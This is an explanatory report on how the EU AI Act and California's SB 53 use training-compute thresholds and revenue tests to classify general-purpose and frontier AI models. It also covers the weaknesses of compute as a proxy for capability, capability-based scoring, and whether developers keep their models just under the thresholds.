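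In the EU, the result now carries penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### How general is general enough

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't matter how the provider releases the model, though models still in research or prototyping don't count. The definition mentions self-supervision only as an illustration, so a general model that learned in some other way also qualifies. In self-supervision, a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next word.

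A provider can't tell from any of this which models fall in the class. The Act's recitals add that a model with at least a billion parameters should qualify if it was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb, because the Commission thought it couldn't list every task a general model should perform. Under this rule, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

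The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is meant to match the recital's billion parameters, but it does so only loosely. The Commission based it on eight existing models with roughly a billion parameters each. The largest had 3.8 billion but is below the threshold because it took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The smallest, with 600 million, was trained on about eleven times as much text as the largest, which put it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10²². The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models in its original sample, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

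A model can meet the test and still be too narrow, or fail it and still be general. Most of the Commission's examples are of narrow models:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription only | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
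| Reading text aloud only | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Music from written prompts and lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games only | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Weather modelling only | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The transcription model produces text and has ten times the necessary compute, but it performs only one task. If its provider adds translation, summaries and answers to questions about a recording, the model becomes more general with each addition, and the guidelines don't specify which addition makes it a general-purpose model. The compute threshold therefore works well for large chat models, which were clearly general already, but the category remains as vague as before for the cases that need a ruling.

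The language condition can also exclude a model that is arguably general-purpose. ESM3 is a biology model that predicts and designs proteins, and training it took about 10²⁴ FLOP. It works with strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of a protein, which isn't language in the ordinary sense. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it is general-purpose because it can do many different protein tasks with little retraining and other developers can build on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts AI as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks within one field, such as structural biology. The Commission's exception for general models that fail the test could cover ESM3. But a provider is unlikely to invoke an exception that would bring it only paperwork, so someone at the Commission would have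 to take up the case.

### The presumption at 10²⁵

A small chatbot can be general-purpose without being advanced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reserves "frontier AI" for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. The AI Act makes a similar distinction with its class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models have additional duties to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

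The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Two of Meta's models fall on opposite sides of the line:

- Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

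Meta could have taken the smaller model over the line without enlarging it, by training it on about 24 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out some of what counts. Under the guidelines, a provider must add its own later training to the total, along with the computing power it used to generate private training data, including data it threw away. A model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at first would cross the line if its provider spent another 2 × 10²⁴ teaching it to reason. (If another company does the extra training, the one-third rule for modified models applies instead.)

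A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model should stay out of the class, normally by trying to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. It would support this with benchmark results or forecasts, together with details such as the model's size and training data. The provider has to prove its case, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards won't help, because the Commission treats them as a way of complying with the law, not as evidence that the model is less dangerous.

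If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it notifies the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also add a model below 10²⁵ to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These procedures matter because the class is defined relative to the most advanced models, while the threshold is a fixed number. The Commission expects those models to improve, so a provider whose model is just over 10²⁵ will have an increasingly strong argument for leaving the class, until nearly every provider near the threshold can make it. The Commission could avoid a queue of such requests by raising the threshold through a delegated act, but it doesn't appear to have done so by early December 2026. The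 2026 amendment also kept the notification procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version of 27 July 2026, still sets the two-week limit.

### California's 10²⁶ and its revenue test

California set its threshold ten times higher in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output that suits many distinctive tasks, and trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total.

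The law then divides frontier developers by revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a "large frontier developer" also has gross annual revenue of more than $500 million, and must publish a framework describing how it governs its AI. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations therefore has only these duties at first, but takes on the full set once its revenue exceeds $500 million, even if the model stays the same. A company with revenue of $5 billion and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under SB 53.

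The revenue test partly adopts the idea of regulating companies instead of models, and it spares small developers the full duties. But revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's power to add a capable model that falls below the numerical cut-off. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. The definitions are due for review every year.

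### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, keeps the best public counts, but they date from mid-2025 and the true numbers are certainly higher now.

| Cut-off | What it signals | Known models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | General-purpose model (EU), if it also generates language, images or video | At least 324, before checking what they generate |
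| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk (EU) | 33, with another 22 that might be |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier model (California), if it is also general | 2, one of them a speculative estimate |

The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. On that trend, California's class will grow from a handful of models to hundreds in five years unless legislators change the threshold.

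How much this matters depends on what the class is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold was already too low for that purpose before the duties began, since 33 models exceeded it. A threshold at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, Grok-3's, would have tracked the frontier better. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only six of those, including Grok-3, reach that level. But a developer can check whether it meets a fixed threshold from its own records, whereas a relative threshold would also depend on its rivals' training runs, which might be secret.

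### Why compute has become a weaker measure

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a better basis for cut-offs than any other measure they considered, because it rises with a model's capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, but they can't test what a model can do until it exists.

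The link between compute and capability has loosened since then, partly because training has become more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, a model of the same ability would need 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although it would be just as useful to someone planning a crime. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover models that are no longer advanced, and it misses models whose abilities would once have required enough compute to exceed it.

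Developers also get better results from a trained model by having it work through a problem at length before answering, or produce many answers and choose the best. Erben and colleagues name this as one reason why compute in the main training run predicts capability less well than it used to. These methods use more computing power when the model answers questions, but that doesn't count towards the training total.

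In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model gains some of the large one's ability with relatively little compute. The Commission's guidelines let the small model's provider leave out the compute used to train the large model, for the practical reason that the provider may not know the figure. The official total can therefore be a small fraction of the compute behind the small model's abilities.

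CERRE objects to these cut-offs because classifying models by a single quantity departs from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design. A neutral rule would depend on what a model does, regardless of how its developer built it. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may later use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose.

### Scoring generality directly

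Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked out how such a test might look, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They began with 14 mental abilities from research on human and artificial intelligence and chose four domains that they thought mattered most for generality:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant item in a stream of data;
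- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability, following written instructions that human reviewers have checked. A logic puzzle in plain words might rate high on reasoning and low on search. To measure reasoning, the evaluators group the questions by how much reasoning they demand and discard those that demand even more of some other ability. The tested model's score is the level of demand at which it gets half the answers right. Unlike an ordinary average, this score doesn't make 80% on an easy benchmark look better than 60% on a hard one.

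The evaluators then combine the scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many domains reach a pass mark. Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 models, and the averages ran from 0.57 for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. The type of average made little difference, because most models performed about as well in one domain as in another. The pass mark mattered much more, since by their figures eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5.

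| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes |
| DeepSeek's distilled 14B model | 4.13 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No |

These scores show that a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. DeepSeek made the 14B model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own much larger R1. The Qwen model has about 14 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a twenty-fifth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, which scored lower than DeepSeek's 14B model. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, yet it beat GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

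A test of capability needs a cut-off too. Burden and colleagues describe a score of 4.0 as matching most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, but by their own figures GPT-4o falls just short. It would be odd to say that GPT-4o, which people use for everything from recipes to contracts, isn't general-purpose. Part of the trouble is that the score measures how hard a question a model can answer in each domain, so a model that does many easy things competently gets a low score. Burden and colleagues leave the cut-off to the authorities and advise them to review it regularly.

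They also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that level 3 would mean a question that one person in 1,000 can answer. Level 5 would then require testing about 100,000 people to find one success, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. Even without the human comparison, a 16,000-question test is a lot to ask of a small company that can estimate its training compute with a quick calculation. For now, it is probably sensible to use compute to decide which models to examine, and capability tests to settle the doubtful cases. The Act already allows this for systemic risk, since providers can rebut the presumption with benchmark results. Another study in the same series, listed in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes identifying the most advanced models by combining diverse benchmarks into a simple measure of capability.

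### Do developers stop just short of the line?

Critics of fixed categories predicted that firms would design their products to avoid them. If they do, there should be unusually many models just below a cut-off and unusually few just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching, and the car industry is a clear example.

The US gas guzzler tax applies to new cars that travel fewer than 22.5 miles per gallon in official tests. It rises in steps from $1,000 just below that threshold to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. A car rated at 22.4 costs its maker $1,000 in tax that a car rated at 22.5 avoids, although the second car saves only about 2.4 gallons of petrol over 12,000 miles. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that, with ratings measured to the nearest tenth of a mile per gallon, more cars than expected were just on the favourable side of the steps and fewer were just short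 of them. They found the same pattern in the ratings on window stickers, where 29.5 is rounded to 30 but 29.4 to 29. Manufacturers had evidently made tiny adjustments to cross the thresholds.

Those adjustments at least saved a little fuel. Japan's fuel-economy targets also changed in steps, becoming easier as cars got heavier, and some manufacturers responded by adding weight. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that about a tenth of cars were made heavier, by around 110 kilograms on average. The rule used weight as a proxy for the kind of car, as compute is used for capability, and so encouraged firms to change the weight itself.

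No comparable study appears to have found bunching among AI models, but it would be hard to detect in the public data. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer deliberately stopped at 9 × 10²⁴, the estimate could fall anywhere between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵. Six of the models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, where gaming should have left a gap. This is very weak evidence against gaming, because some of those developers had finished training before the EU settled on its threshold, and the list leaves out models below the threshold.

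The largest developers have not kept their training compute below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3 used an estimated 46 times that amount, and a company that wants the best model in the world can't stop at the threshold to avoid some safety evaluations. Second-tier developers are more likely to deliberately stay under it, because a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would sell about as well for them as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission also gives them some room by accepting honest estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

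Distillation would be a better way to stay under the threshold than stopping training early, because it would sacrifice less capability. It would also be harder to recognise as avoidance, because developers already distil models to make them cheaper to run, and small, capable models would be common with or without the AI Act.

The Commission's AI Office can look for bunching more easily than outside researchers can. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document the computational resources they used and give the AI Office the documents on request. Most free, open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt. For the rest, the office could collect figures from both sides of 10²⁵ and plot them, as Sallee and Slemrod did with cars. It would need data on several years of models to see a pattern, and providers have faced fines only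 since August.
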